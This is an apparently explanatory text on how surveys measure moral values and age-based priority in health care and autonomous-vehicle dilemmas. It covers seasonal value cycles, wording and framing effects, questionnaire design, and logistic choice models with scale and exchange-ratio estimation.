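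Hohm, O'Shea and Schaller (2024), in *Do moral values change with the seasons?*, analyzed 232,975 responses that Americans gave between 2011 and 2020 on yourmorals.org, where volunteers fill in questionnaires about their values. The questionnaire measures how strongly people endorse care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers call the last three "binding" values because they hold groups together.

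In the data for 2017 and 2018, endorsement of binding values was highest around March and September and lowest around June and December. Hohm and colleagues then preregistered a test of a curve with peaks and troughs fixed at those times, using data from eight other years. The curve fitted every year except 2019. Care and fairness showed no consistent cycle.

Over the decade, the curve explained about 14 per cent of the variation in weekly averages of binding values. However, averaging hundreds of people removes most of the differences between them, so even a tiny shift they share stands out. When the researchers analysed individual responses, the standardised coefficient was 0.08, which corresponds to about 0.6 per cent of the variation between people. If we picked one person at the spring peak and another at the summer trough, the spring respondent would have the higher score only about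 56 per cent of the time.

Even this small difference could reflect a change in who responded rather than in anyone's values. Conservatives endorse binding values more strongly than liberals, so a website that attracted more conservatives in March and more liberals in June would show the same cycle. To check, Hohm and colleagues analysed another 24,199 responses from 2021 and 2022 that included personal details. Women were overrepresented in spring, and older and wealthier people in summer and winter. The cycle was too weak to be statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for such differences, which made it stronger. That makes it less likely that sampling alone explains the cycle, though differences that the questionnaire did not record could still explain it.

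Canada and Australia showed similar cycles with two peaks, while Britain had a dip only in summer. Australia's seasons are reversed, but shifting a cycle with peaks in March and September by six months leaves the peaks in the same months. The Australian data therefore can't show whether the weather or the calendar is responsible.

Hohm and colleagues think anxiety is part of the explanation, because it follows a similar cycle and people who feel threatened tend to value group cohesion more. In their analysis, anxiety accounted for less than a tenth of the seasonal effect when they measured it by questionnaire, and about a fifth when they used Google searches for words such as "anxiety".

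In *Seasonal cycles in basic human values*, Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller (2026) extended the search to ten broader values, such as security, tradition and pleasure. They used answers from 31,981 Americans who visited the same website between 2007 and 2020. Because many weeks had few respondents, they combined all the years into one calendar year with 52 weekly averages. Four values had cycles that remained significant whichever year the researchers left out and however they scored the answers.

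| Value | Main peak | Second peak | Variation between weekly averages explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | February and March | August and September (smaller) | 17 |
| Achievement | January and early February | July (smaller) | 18 |
| Power | January and early February | July (smaller) | 19 |
| Benevolence | April | October (about equal) | 13 |

Conformity resembles the binding values in meaning and timing, so the researchers regard this result as a partial replication. They had not predicted the other three cycles. They suggest that New Year's resolutions could explain why achievement and power peak in January, but they have no explanation for July.

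The curve can have one or two peaks a year, and the researchers let the data determine the height and timing of each wave, which gives it four adjustable numbers. Such a curve would explain about 8 per cent of the variation in 52 random averages (4 divided by 51), so the percentages in the table are less impressive than they look. The published significance tests appear to treat the curve as if it had only one adjustable number. In a test that allowed for all four, power would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, achievement and conformity would be borderline, and benevolence would be well short of significance. Leaving out one year at a time guards against a single unusual year, but it offers little protection against chance because most of the data stay the same. The earlier study provides stronger evidence, because Hohm and colleagues fixed the shape of their curve before testing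 it on new years.

Like the earlier study, this one can't show how much any one person changes. The same weekly averages could result from everyone shifting slightly, from a few people shifting a lot, or from different people visiting the website at different times of year. Bazaz and colleagues had too little information about their respondents to adjust for the last possibility. To measure individual change, researchers would have to follow the same people for at least a year and ask each question twice per session to estimate the noise in their answers.

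Neither questionnaire asked who should go first at a lift or in a hospital. One reason for putting old people first is close to respect for authority and tradition, so it might count slightly more in March than in June. Concern for people who are frail, or who have had fewer years of life, has more to do with care and fairness, which showed no consistent cycle.

Bazaz and colleagues warn that seasonal cycles could distort comparisons between countries surveyed at different times of year. This is unlikely to have affected the 13-country vaccine survey much, because such small seasonal shifts could hardly explain why China differed from the other countries.

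## How the wording and format of a question change the answer

People's answers about age also depend on how researchers ask the question. Comparing separate surveys is a poor way to measure this effect, because the respondents differ as well as the questions. In *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?*, Diederich, Winkelhage and Wirsik (2011) avoided this problem by asking the same 2,031 German adults several kinds of question, in face-to-face interviews in summer 2009.

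### Several questions, one sample

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is it justifiable to treat the elderly before all others? | 50.2% yes |
| Is it justifiable to treat children before all others? | 72.5% yes |
| Is it justifiable to treat people of working age before all others? | 83.6% no |
| Two patients have life-threatening illnesses. Who should be first? | 26.5% the younger, 18.7% the one 30 years older, 20.5% a lottery, 34.4% no answer |
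| After a fire, would you treat younger casualties before older ones? | 28.3% yes, 53.5% no, 18.3% no answer |
| Should younger patients be preferred for donor kidneys? | 39.3% agree, 50.7% disagree, 10% no answer |
| Which of three described patients should be first, and which last? | 43-year-olds first, then 25-year-olds, 68-year-olds and the oldest |

The yes-or-no questions let respondents favour one group without giving up anything for another. Since 50.2 per cent said yes to the elderly and 72.5 per cent said yes to children, at least 22.7 per cent must have said yes to both. Only 31.9 per cent favoured exactly one of the three groups, and most of those chose children. Another 10.2 per cent said yes to all three and 16.9 per cent said no to all three, and both of these answers in practice give no age group priority.

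Someone can answer yes both times without strictly contradicting themselves, because interviewers asked what was "justifiable". A person can think that a hospital may put children first, or may put the elderly first, without thinking that it must do either. So the 50.2 per cent is the share of people who would tolerate priority for the elderly, not the share who want it.

The labels used for patient groups also affect the answer. "Elderly" suggests frailty and illness, while "people of working age" suggests people who are mostly well. In the choice experiment, respondents saw each patient's age alongside the severity of the illness, quality of life, lifestyle, family and occupation, so they did not have to infer poor health from old age. That may be why they no longer favoured the elderly. Children could not rank first because the youngest patient in the experiment was 25.

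It is harder to explain why the 43-year-olds came ahead of the 25-year-olds. Diederich and colleagues mention a theory that people give priority to the most productive ages, and suggest that respondents may be reluctant to say so when asked directly. Age is less conspicuous when it is one of six attributes.

Age scored 12, health status 50 and quality of life 25 on a scale where the importance of all six attributes adds up to 100. Such scores normally depend on the gap between the most and least favoured version of each attribute. Here the illness was either light or severe. If the researchers had compared moderate illness with severe illness, health status would probably have scored lower and age higher.

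When respondents had to compare two dangerously ill patients, a third gave no answer, although interviewers did not offer "don't know" as an option. Only 2 to 4 per cent gave no answer to the yes-or-no questions about the elderly and children. Many people apparently wanted to avoid deciding against someone. Among those who picked a patient, 59 per cent picked the younger. A researcher who reported only those answers would find a majority for the young, although only about a quarter of the whole sample had chosen the younger patient.

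The interviewers had said only that one patient was 30 years older than the other, which could mean ages 50 and 20 or 90 and 60. They then asked everyone who had not chosen the younger patient to suppose that the older one was "very old", which respondents typically took to mean 80 or over. Total support for the younger patient rose to about 39 per cent, assuming that those who had already chosen the younger patient would still do so.

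The other answers to this follow-up look suspicious. About two thirds of the people who had chosen the older patient switched to the lottery, and almost as large a share of those who had chosen the lottery switched to the older patient. Hearing that a patient is very old seems an unlikely reason to switch from a lottery to choosing that patient, so two labels may have been swapped in the data.

The fire and kidney questions were only about whether the young should come first, so a "no" could mean equal treatment or priority for the old. Their answer scales also differed. More than half of those who agreed about kidneys only "rather" agreed, and some of them might have said no to a yes-or-no question like the one about the fire. Support for the young could also have been higher for kidneys because a young patient may benefit from one for longer.

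A question about dialysis gave respondents no way to reject an age limit, though many might have wanted to. Interviewers asked them to imagine that Germany had an age limit of 65 for publicly funded dialysis, then asked whether healthier patients above the limit should be exempt. About 61 per cent said yes and 19 per cent said no.

Diederich and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that Germans accept age as a criterion. This is fair for a general rule favouring the young over the old, because a majority did not support such a rule in any scenario question. The conclusion is too strong if it means that age has no influence, because age affected choices between described patients, and most respondents thought it justifiable to put children first.

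### Lives saved and lives lost

Two descriptions of the same policy can lead people to value age differently. In *How Do People Value Life?*, Li, Vietri and colleagues (2010) asked people to rate policies for allocating vaccine during a flu epidemic. When the researchers described the policies in terms of lives saved, participants judged them by the years of life gained. When the researchers used lives lost instead, participants considered how long the beneficiaries had already lived and gave priority to the young.

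Li and colleagues had predicted this. They reasoned that "saved" makes people think about the years a survivor has left, while "lost" makes them think about what a victim loses, and the death of a young person feels more tragic.

Suppose a vaccine could go to a 20-year-old or a 60-year-old. The 20-year-old has an unrelated illness, so both would live for another 20 years. Someone who counts years left would see a tie, while someone who counts years lived would put the 20-year-old first. In an ordinary case, where the 20-year-old would live for another 60 years, both ways of counting favour the younger person, so a researcher who used only such cases could miss the effect of the wording.

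When two wordings of a question produce different answers, researchers can give each wording to a random half of the sample and report the results separately. Neither answer is obviously a mistake, and averaging the two would hide the difference.

Wording can also change how fair people think an allocation method is. In *Attribute framing affects the perceived fairness of health care allocation principles*, participants usually thought it fairer to select patients by need and similar criteria when the question was about giving care to some patients than when it was about withholding care from others. The wording did not change how fair they thought a random draw was. Asking only who should receive treatment may therefore make these criteria look more popular, compared with a lottery, than asking who should go without.

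Asking whom to harm instead of whom to save changes the moral question as well as the wording, because many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. *Valuing different human lives* reports that age strongly influenced decisions about whom to save, but that people see young and old as more equal in their right not to be harmed or killed than in their right to be helped or saved. People may therefore show less preference for the young when asked which pedestrian a car should kill than when asked which patient a doctor should treat, even if the same researcher asks both questions with the same answer options.

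### When equal treatment is an option

The Moral Machine made visitors choose which group would die. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argued that this format is bad at detecting a wish for equal treatment. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a questionnaire. One version asked whether self-driving cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people, with similar questions about sex, fitness, social status and other features. The other version added the option of treating both groups' lives equally.

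When participants had to choose whom to save, the results closely matched those of the Moral Machine. When they could also choose equal treatment, about 80 per cent did so for children and elderly people. The change was larger for sex, with 87.7 per cent saving women over men in the forced version but 97.9 per cent choosing equal treatment when they could. In another study, 89.9 per cent preferred a car that considered only the situation, such as how many people were in danger, over one that also considered personal features such as age.

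In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argued that the new option was more attractive partly because of its wording. The word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. They note that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy. Bigman and Gray had tested a less flattering version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex, fitness and status, but for half the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the original study. Even a fall of 27 points would leave support for equal treatment by age at just over half.

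Awad and colleagues also argue that people who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided on other grounds, such as who was crossing legally. Let f be the share of visitors who did so. The average effect of age is zero for them and at most 1 for everyone else, so the overall effect is at most 1 − f. The measured effect was 0.49, so at most 51 per cent of visitors ignored age.

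If 80 per cent of visitors wanted equal treatment, many of them must have saved the young anyway. That would not be irrational, because someone can think that a car should ignore age but still save the child when forced to choose a victim. Bigman and Gray's experiment suggests that many people do this. Random assignment should have put similar numbers of equality supporters in each group, yet the group without the equality option still favoured the young. These supporters prefer equal treatment first and saving the young second, and a forced choice shows only the second preference.

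The Moral Machine also had an optional page where visitors could adjust a slider for each factor after making their 13 decisions. Putting the age slider in the middle meant treating young and old equally. The answers from 585,531 users leaned clearly towards the young, and the middle was not the most common position. For social status, however, users mostly chose equality even though their decisions had favoured people of high status.

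The slider results are good evidence that some preference for the young remains when people can reject it. But each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where the user set it. Users had also just made forced choices and may have wanted to be consistent with them. The result for status shows that these influences did not fully determine users' answers.

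An option to treat people equally does not always attract a majority. About a third of the French respondents in the fair innings survey had no preference between patients, and most British respondents chose the younger of two patients for a ventilator even though they could have chosen to toss a coin. The reason may be that respondents in those surveys considered two particular patients, whereas Bigman and Gray asked for a rule to program into every car.

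A third option can also be popular when there is a good reason to prefer one of the others. *Do respondents completing abstract, hypothetical priority-setting exercises agree with the policy implications* (Shah, Chapman and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of British adults about which of two groups of patients the health service should treat. (The text gives 400 respondents, but the tables add up to 300.) In the simplest case, the only difference between the groups was that treatment would add ten years of life for one and five for the other. When respondents had to choose a group, 80.3 per cent chose the one that would gain ten years, but 83.0 per cent split the funding evenly when they were allowed to.

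These people were probably reluctant to leave either group with nothing. Few of them can have thought that five years was worth as much as ten. Splitting the money is also a workable compromise between groups, whereas one ventilator cannot be split between two patients. It would be a mistake to count these answers as indifference, and a question with only two options would not record them at all. Shah and colleagues asked each question both ways. On average, only 2 per cent of respondents switched their choice from one group to the other, so the forced answers seem to show which way people leaned.

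### Young, middle-aged and old

Davies warns that comparing only the young with the old doesn't show whether people want to put the young first or the old last. People with either preference would choose the young over the old, but they would disagree about the middle-aged, whom many surveys leave out. Davies counts people aged 35 and under as young and those aged 60 and over as old.

| Comparison | Extra priority for the young | Lower priority for the old | Priority for the younger at every age |
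|---|---|---|---|
| Young and old | young | young | young |
| Young and middle-aged | young | equal | young |
| Middle-aged and old | equal | middle-aged | middle-aged |

A survey therefore needs all three comparisons. To test whether people support a cut-off at 70, Davies recommends comparing patients just above 70 with patients just below it, not with children. To test for a preference that continues throughout life, researchers need several pairs at different ages.

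The German choice experiment included four ages, so it gives more information than a comparison of two. Respondents put both groups of younger adults ahead of the 68-year-olds, and the 68-year-olds ahead of the oldest patients. This fits lower priority for the old better than extra priority for the young, especially since the 25-year-olds did not come first. The experiment did not include children, who might still get extra priority.

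People may also think that age matters only when the gap is large. They would put a 30-year-old ahead of a 70-year-old, but treat a 50-year-old as equal to either. Davies points out that this leads to a paradox when all three need the same treatment, because the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old each have a claim equal to the 50-year-old's, but their claims are not equal to each other.

No simple score can represent this pattern, because if the first two people have equal scores and so do the last two, all three scores must be equal. A rule that gives priority only when the age gap is more than, say, 30 years would fit the choices between pairs, but it would not determine whom to choose from all three. Researchers can find out what people would do by asking them to choose between three patients at once, as Diederich and colleagues did.

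### Abstract and concrete patients

Researchers often leave out disease names and other details to keep them from influencing the answers, but respondents may then not understand what they are choosing. Comerford, Tufte-Hewett and Bridger (2023), in *Public preferences to trade-off gains in total health for health equality*, tested this with 495 people in the United States and Britain, using questions about rich and poor people rather than young and old.

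In one question, respondents chose between two health programmes. The first would add 1.7 years of life for the richest fifth of the population and 1.3 years for the poorest fifth. The second would add 1.3 years for the richest and less for the poorest, so it is worse for everyone but narrows the gap between rich and poor. The share of respondents who chose this "levelling down" was 36.2 per cent when the researchers described an unnamed health programme, and 26.4 per cent when they described the programme as a way to distribute scarce COVID-19 medication.

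Comerford and colleagues think confusion explains part of the levelling down. About 30 per cent of respondents contradicted themselves across the five questions, and 63.9 per cent of these people levelled down, compared with 17.5 per cent of the others. But the COVID-19 version did not reduce the number of contradictions, which suggests that it did not work by reducing confusion. Some people may have been less willing to give up years of life for equality once they pictured a real disease.

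The concrete version also gave respondents more information. It described how the state of Utah had rationed medication and said that income predicts the risk of dying from COVID-19. This information supports helping the poor and provides little reason to choose a programme that gives them less, but it could have made respondents think more about saving lives than about equality in general.

Shah and colleagues made a similar comparison involving patients' ages. Their abstract questions stated only how long patients would live without their illness, so respondents had to infer that people with 20 years left were probably older than people with 40. Later, concrete questions described the same cases in ordinary language and stated the patients' ages. In one case, the benefits to a younger and an older group were equal after adjusting for quality of life. Support for the younger group rose from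 59.7 per cent in the abstract version to 70.3 per cent in the concrete version.

A third of respondents changed their answer to this question, 66 towards the younger group and 34 away from it. Some people change their answer even when asked the same question twice, but this random error alone should move about as many people in one direction as in the other, so something about the second version made a difference.

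Stating the ages is a plausible cause, but the researchers also removed the diagrams and described quality of life in words instead of percentages. The concrete questions always came last, too, when respondents had more practice. The study does clearly show that hints about age are not enough. The researchers also discussed some of the abstract cases with 18 people in focus groups, and only one person seemed to notice that the patients' ages differed between two of the cases.

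### Do people accept the policies their choices imply?

Someone who consistently chooses younger patients might still oppose a policy of prioritising them. Diederich and colleagues describe earlier focus groups in which participants usually chose the younger of two patients, but most then rejected age as a general criterion. They also cite a survey by Bowling in which 80 per cent agreed that expensive technology should be available to everyone regardless of age, while 50 per cent agreed that the young should have higher priority if rationing was unavoidable. At least 30 per cent must have agreed with both statements.

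These views can be consistent, because the statement about technology describes an ideal and the one about rationing describes what to do when that ideal can't be met. People may also worry about how institutions would use a rule. One participant in the British focus groups called age discrimination "a bit of a slippery slope", a concern that does not arise in a single choice between two imaginary patients.

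Shah and colleagues asked respondents directly whether they agreed with what their choices seemed to imply. They inferred views about age from two cases that were alike except that the patients in one were much older. The researchers suggested to respondents who chose the same group in both cases that they thought priority should not depend on age, and to those whose choices differed that they thought it should. Overall, 55.3 per cent agreed with the interpretation, 20.7 per cent disagreed and 24.0 per cent said that it depended.

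This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most respondents probably had not noticed the patients' ages. Of those told that they thought age should not matter, 53.7 per cent agreed, as did 64.4 per cent of the 45 people told that they thought it should. Some may have accepted whatever the researchers suggested, a tendency that Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers offered two more interpretations, about severe illness and patients close to death. More than 60 per cent of respondents agreed with each of these, and 28.7 per cent agreed with all three interpretations. That is more than the roughly 23 per cent expected if agreement with one interpretation were unrelated to agreement with another. Most of those who did not agree said "it depends", and many explained that terms such as "very ill" were too vague or that every case was different. The result therefore does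 not mean that most people reject the policies their choices imply.

### What a sound questionnaire would include

Suppose a hospital wants to know when people would give an elderly person precedence for its lifts and ventilators. It could describe people aged 30, 50 and 70 and ask who should go first in each pair, which makes three questions for the lift and three for the ventilator. The ventilator descriptions should state each person's chance of survival and years left to live. The lift descriptions should state how easily each person can stand and wait. Repeating two of the questions later would show how often respondents contradict themselves.

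The questions should name the setting and state the ages in plain language. As a short check, researchers could ask respondents to repeat the stated chance of survival and say whether they believed it. In the ventilator question, a random half of the respondents would read about who would be saved and the other half about who would die.

Each question should offer four answers: the younger person, the older person, equal claims, and unable to decide. The survey should then ask anyone who picks neither person whom they would choose if staff had to pick one, and whether they would rather draw lots or go by order of arrival. The hospital should report both the first answer and the follow-up, because the first shows whether people want age to count and the follow-up shows which person they favour when pressed.

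A questionnaire can measure how strong a preference is by varying what each side stands to gain. For example, a survey described in Gavi's *Would you save more lives or more years of life?* measured how many 75-year-olds people would give up to save one 55-year-old. Researchers can also use such answers to estimate weights.

Finally, respondents should see two opposing rules for each setting, such as "younger patients first when survival chances are equal" and "age makes no difference". The rules should appear in random order, and respondents should not be told which one their choices imply. If someone picks a rule that conflicts with their choices, the questionnaire should show them the conflict, ask for a reason, and let them change either the rule or the choices.

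## Turning choices into a number for precedence

A survey about who should take a lift first produces a tally of choices. To decide between new claimants, who will differ in ways that no respondent saw, a designer also has to know how much each consideration mattered to respondents. Researchers usually estimate this with a logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley-Terry model, which relates the weights in a person's score to the probability of each answer.

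### From answers to weights

In the model of precedence used so far, a person picks claimant A over claimant B when A's lead in the scores, plus some noise, is greater than zero. Suppose the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. The probability of each answer then follows the formula that Keswani and colleagues use for their kidney patients:

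ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σₖ wₖ · (Aₖ − Bₖ)

Aₖ and Bₖ are the claimants' values on attribute k, and wₖ is the attribute's weight. The left side is the log-odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0. A probability of 70 per cent has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and log-odds of 0.847. Log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 88 per cent.

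The researcher knows the attributes and the answers but not the weights. A computer tries many sets of weights and keeps the set that makes the observed answers most probable. In a very simple survey, the researcher can calculate the weights by hand. Suppose two people reach a lift together, and the only difference between them is that one is elderly. If 70 per cent of respondents put the elderly person first, being elderly has a weight of 0.847. The researcher then tells respondents that the other person will have to wait for the next lift, and varies the length of the wait. If respondents split evenly when the wait is five minutes, then 0.847 − 5w = 0, and each minute has a weight of 0.169.

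These two weights let the model predict answers to new questions. For a ten-minute wait, the log-odds are 0.847 − 1.69 = −0.843, so the model predicts that 30 per cent of people will put the elderly person first. If a later survey finds 45 per cent, the effect of waiting time is not linear, and the model needs another term.

Age often needs more than one weight too. *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South* presents a choice experiment in six European countries and reports the results as odds ratios, whose logarithms are the weights. German respondents' odds of choosing a 40-year-old were 1.39 times their odds of choosing a 20-year-old. Compared with the same 20-year-old, the ratio was 0.87 for a 60-year-old and 0.81 for an 80-year-old. The corresponding weights are 0.33, −0.14 and −0.21. A single weight per year of age can't produce a rise followed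 by a fall, so each age needs its own.

### Letting a weight depend on the context

To find out whether old age counts differently in two contexts, a researcher splits its weight into two parts:

weight(c) = base + shift(c)

The base is the weight in a chosen starting context, and the shift is the change from that weight to the weight in context c. The shift is an interaction term, like b · c in the earlier formula for the old claimant's lead. Luyten, Kessels and colleagues ran a British choice experiment on vaccination programmes with 1,499 people. They estimated the importance of a patient's age separately for four types of infectious disease, which is equivalent to estimating one base and three shifts.

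An estimated shift is never exactly zero, so the researcher has to compare it with what chance could produce. Imagine that 400 people answer the lift question in one context and 70 per cent put the elderly person first, while 400 others answer it in a second context and 60 per cent do. The log-odds are 0.847 and 0.405, so the shift is −0.442. The standard error of a log-odds, its typical chance error, is

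1 / √(n · p · (1 − p))

where n is the number of respondents and p the share who chose the elderly person. This gives 0.109 and 0.102 for the two groups and 0.149 for the difference between them. The shift is about three times its standard error, which chance alone would rarely produce. With only 50 people in each group, the standard error would be 0.42, and the same shift would prove little.

The calculation assumes that each respondent answers once. Ten answers from one person carry less information than answers from ten people, and a researcher who ignores this will underestimate the standard error. The two groups should also be alike, which researchers can achieve by randomly assigning respondents to contexts. But even a large, well-run survey that finds a clearly significant shift can't show by itself that people value precedence for the elderly less in the second context.

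### Why noisier answers shrink every weight

The table continues the lift example with the rest of its figures, all of them invented.

| | Context one | Context two |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly person first, no wait for the other | 70% | 60% |
| Elderly person first, five-minute wait | 50% | 50% |
| Elderly person first, ten-minute wait | 30% | 40% |
| Weight of being elderly | 0.847 | 0.405 |
| Weight of each minute | 0.169 | 0.081 |
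| Minutes that precedence is worth | 5 | 5 |

In both contexts, respondents let the elderly person go first as long as this makes the other person wait less than five extra minutes. The weight on being elderly is half as large in context two, but so is the weight on a minute's wait, so comparing only the first weight would wrongly suggest that old age matters half as much there. The simplest explanation for the smaller weights is that respondents' answers in context two were noisier, perhaps because the setting was unfamiliar or the question came late in a long survey.

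Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, gives the algebra. The model really contains one more number, a scale μ, which is large when answers are consistent and small when they are noisy. It multiplies every weight:

log-odds = Σₖ μ · wₖ · (Aₖ − Bₖ)

Researchers can estimate only the products μ · wₖ from choices, so they usually set μ to 1 and call the products weights. In the lift example, the true weights could be the same in both contexts, 1 for being elderly and 0.2 for each minute, while the scale μ is 0.847 in the first context and 0.405 in the second. As the noise grows, μ approaches zero and the predicted choices approach an even split between the options, whatever people value.

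Noise in this sense includes carelessness and unstable responses, along with anything else that affects a choice but does not appear in the description of the claimants. When a researcher pools many people's answers, noise also includes their disagreements. Respondents with firm but opposite views can bring a result as close to 50 per cent as respondents who guess.

In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt give examples of published papers affected by this problem. They also use data from two choice experiments to show that reported weights change with arbitrary decisions about how to fix the scale.

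The vaccine experiment in six European countries shows how easily it could happen. These are the weights for Italy and Sweden, calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Attribute of the candidate for vaccination | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly increased risk of death, compared with average | 1.47 | 2.65 |
| Works in essential services, compared with not employed | 0.82 | 1.44 |
| Employed and losing income, compared with not employed | 0.51 | 0.55 |
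| Aged 80, compared with 20 | 0.11 | −0.36 |

Essential work counts 0.56 times as much as a strongly increased risk of death in the Italian sample and 0.54 times as much in the Swedish sample, so the two agree almost exactly on the relative importance of these factors. Both weights are about 1.8 times as large in Sweden, but this may be because the Italian answers were noisier, rather than because Swedish respondents care more about both factors.

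Noise can't explain the whole table, though. If it were the only difference, lost income would also count 1.8 times as much in Sweden, but it counts about the same. The weights for 80-year-olds have opposite signs, and multiplying by a positive scale factor can't change a sign. The Italian weight could be slightly negative, since its interval runs from −0.06 to 0.29, but dividing the Swedish weight by 1.8 gives −0.20, which is still outside that interval. So the Swedish sample probably gave 80-year-olds lower priority than the Italian one.

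Swait and Louviere developed a formal procedure for this kind of comparison. The researcher first finds the single factor that best converts one group's weights into the other's. In the lift example it is 0.48, which turns 0.847 into about 0.405 and 0.169 into 0.081. The researcher then tests whether, after this conversion, one shared set of weights fits both groups' answers about as well as separate sets do. If it does, the raw weights differ only in scale; otherwise, at least one consideration has changed in importance relative to the others.

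*Taste or Scale?* (2026) demonstrates the procedure on simulated choices between cancer treatments. The 500 simulated patients and 500 simulated caregivers had the same preferences but different amounts of noise in their choices. In the raw results, the weight on side effects was clearly significant for patients but only marginally significant for caregivers, which could easily be mistaken for a difference in values. The test correctly found a large difference in scale and no significant difference in preferences. Because the right answer was built into the simulation, this result shows that the procedure can work but not how often it works with real respondents.

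A common factor still does not prove that noise is the cause. The same two columns of numbers would appear if people cared half as much about both age and waiting, relative to everything the survey left out. Hess and Rose argue that researchers who claimed to have separated differences in scale from differences in preferences had misread the models. A cautious conclusion about the lift is that the balance between age and waiting stayed the same, though the strength of both may have changed.

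### Exchange ratios

For this reason it is better to compare contexts by exchange ratios than by raw weights. An exchange ratio divides one weight by another, and the scale cancels:

(μ · w_elderly) / (μ · w_minute) = w_elderly / w_minute

At the lift, the result is five minutes in both contexts. Respondents can understand and correct this figure, whereas a weight of 0.847 would mean nothing to them. It could be written as an instruction for a machine to let the elderly person go first unless the other person would have to wait more than five minutes.

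A single unit can make very different considerations comparable. *Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic* uses avoided deaths as the unit, drawing on 2,191 responses to a choice experiment in Portugal. People would give up 30 per cent of their income instead of 10 per cent to avoid about 47 deaths a day. They would accept 45 per cent of the population at risk of poverty instead of 25 per cent to avoid about 101 deaths a day. So a 20-percentage-point rise in poverty counted roughly twice as much as losing a further 20 per cent of one's own income.

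Minutes are a good unit for comparing contexts only if a minute's wait is equally bad in each, and it may not be. Someone in an emergency department may suffer far more from five minutes' delay than someone in a shopping centre. If so, precedence for the elderly will be worth fewer minutes in the emergency department, even if people care about the elderly just as much there, because each minute of waiting is worse. A second unit helps to detect this. Suppose the survey also measures precedence by how many metres the other person would have to walk to another lift. If precedence loses half its value in both minutes and metres, people probably give less weight to old age. If it loses value only in minutes, waiting has probably become worse.

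Ratios also need confidence intervals, which can be wide. *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening*, a review of choice experiments, criticises studies that reported ratios without intervals, apparently on the assumption that a ratio of two significant weights must also be significant. The review recommends using either the delta method or the Krinsky-Robb method. The delta method calculates an approximate standard error for the ratio from the errors of both weights. The Krinsky-Robb method draws thousands of pairs of weights from the range that the data allow, computes the ratio for each pair, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the ratios as the interval.

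If the weight of a minute in the lift example has a standard error of 0.030 in both contexts, and the errors in the two weights are independent, the delta method gives an interval of about 2.9 to 7.2 minutes for context one and 0.6 to 9.4 minutes for context two. Noise has left the estimate at five minutes but made the second estimate almost useless. The matching ratios therefore don't establish that people value precedence equally in both contexts, since the true values could differ by four minutes.

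If the weight of a minute were close to zero, the ratio could be enormous or change sign from one sample to the next. The delta method works badly then because it assumes a symmetrical interval. A better solution is to choose a unit that people clearly care about.

### How many older people for one younger?

A person trade-off question directly measures the exchange ratio between people of different kinds. The respondent chooses between saving one person of one kind and saving several of another. The researcher varies how many are in the second group until the respondent, or the sample as a whole, finds the two options equally good.

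Parra-Mujica, Roope and colleagues (2026), in *Public preferences for saving lives versus life-years*, used such questions in 12 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the researchers' account for Gavi, more than 14,000 people had to choose whether a hypothetical life-saving vaccine should go to a 55-year-old with about 30 years left to live, or to one or more 75-year-olds with about ten years left each.

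About two thirds chose the 55-year-old over a single 75-year-old. On average, people would give up about two and a half 75-year-olds to save one 55-year-old. That ratio would be 1 for someone who values every life equally and 3 for someone who adds up years of life.

The two results are consistent under the choice model. Let y be the weight of the 55-year-old's life and z the weight of each 75-year-old's, and suppose that the value of saving several people is the sum of their weights. When the choice is between one person of each age, two thirds choose the younger, so y − z = 0.69. Suppose also that respondents split evenly between saving one 55-year-old and saving 2.5 people aged 75, so y = 2.5z. The weights are then 1.16 and 0.46. They predict that 44 per cent of people would still save one 55-year-old rather than three 75-year-olds, so the average ratio can be below 3 even though a large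 minority have a ratio above 3.

The average also fits poorly with a strong fair innings view. Respondents treated ten years each for 2.5 older people, or 25 years in total, as equal to 30 years for the younger person. A year for a 75-year-old therefore counted about 1.2 times as much as a year for a 55-year-old, whereas fair innings would make it count less. Under the square-root rule from the fair innings example, the 55-year-old's 30 years would be worth 3.2 times as much as a 75-year-old's ten. But some respondents may have wanted to count all lives equally, which would pull down the average even if others followed fair innings.

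Employment changed the ratio considerably:

| Who was working | Ratio of 75-year-olds to one 55-year-old |
|---|---|
| Both or neither | just over 2 |
| Only the 55-year-old | more than 3 |
| Only the 75-year-olds | many respondents preferred the older person |

A reversal in people's choices need not mean that the weight of age has changed with who has a job, because a fixed bonus for working would produce much the same pattern. Suppose the life of a 75-year-old without a job is worth 1, that of a 55-year-old without a job is worth 2.1, and having a job adds 1 to anyone's value. A working 55-year-old is then worth 3.1 non-working 75-year-olds. A non-working 55-year-old, at 2.1, nearly ties with a working 75-year-old, at 2, and in a near tie many people would choose the older person. The numbers stand in for "just over two" and "more than three".

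The researchers suggest that people were thinking about contribution, need or fairness. With a vaccine, respondents may also have thought that people who go out to work are more likely to catch the virus and pass it on. The job bonus would then partly reflect a belief about risk. A question about a heart drug, with the same ages and jobs, would help to separate that belief from the other motives.

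The mean of people's ratios depends on which age group is the numerator. If half of a sample would give up four older people to save one younger, and the other half would give up four younger people to save one older, the ratios of older to younger are 4 and 0.25. Their mean is 2.1, so the sample seems to favour the young. The ratios of younger to older also have a mean of 2.1, so the same sample seems to favour the old. Averaging the logarithms avoids this problem and gives a ratio of 1. Some people would save one younger person rather than any number of older ones. They have no finite ratio to average, so it is clearer to report their share separately.

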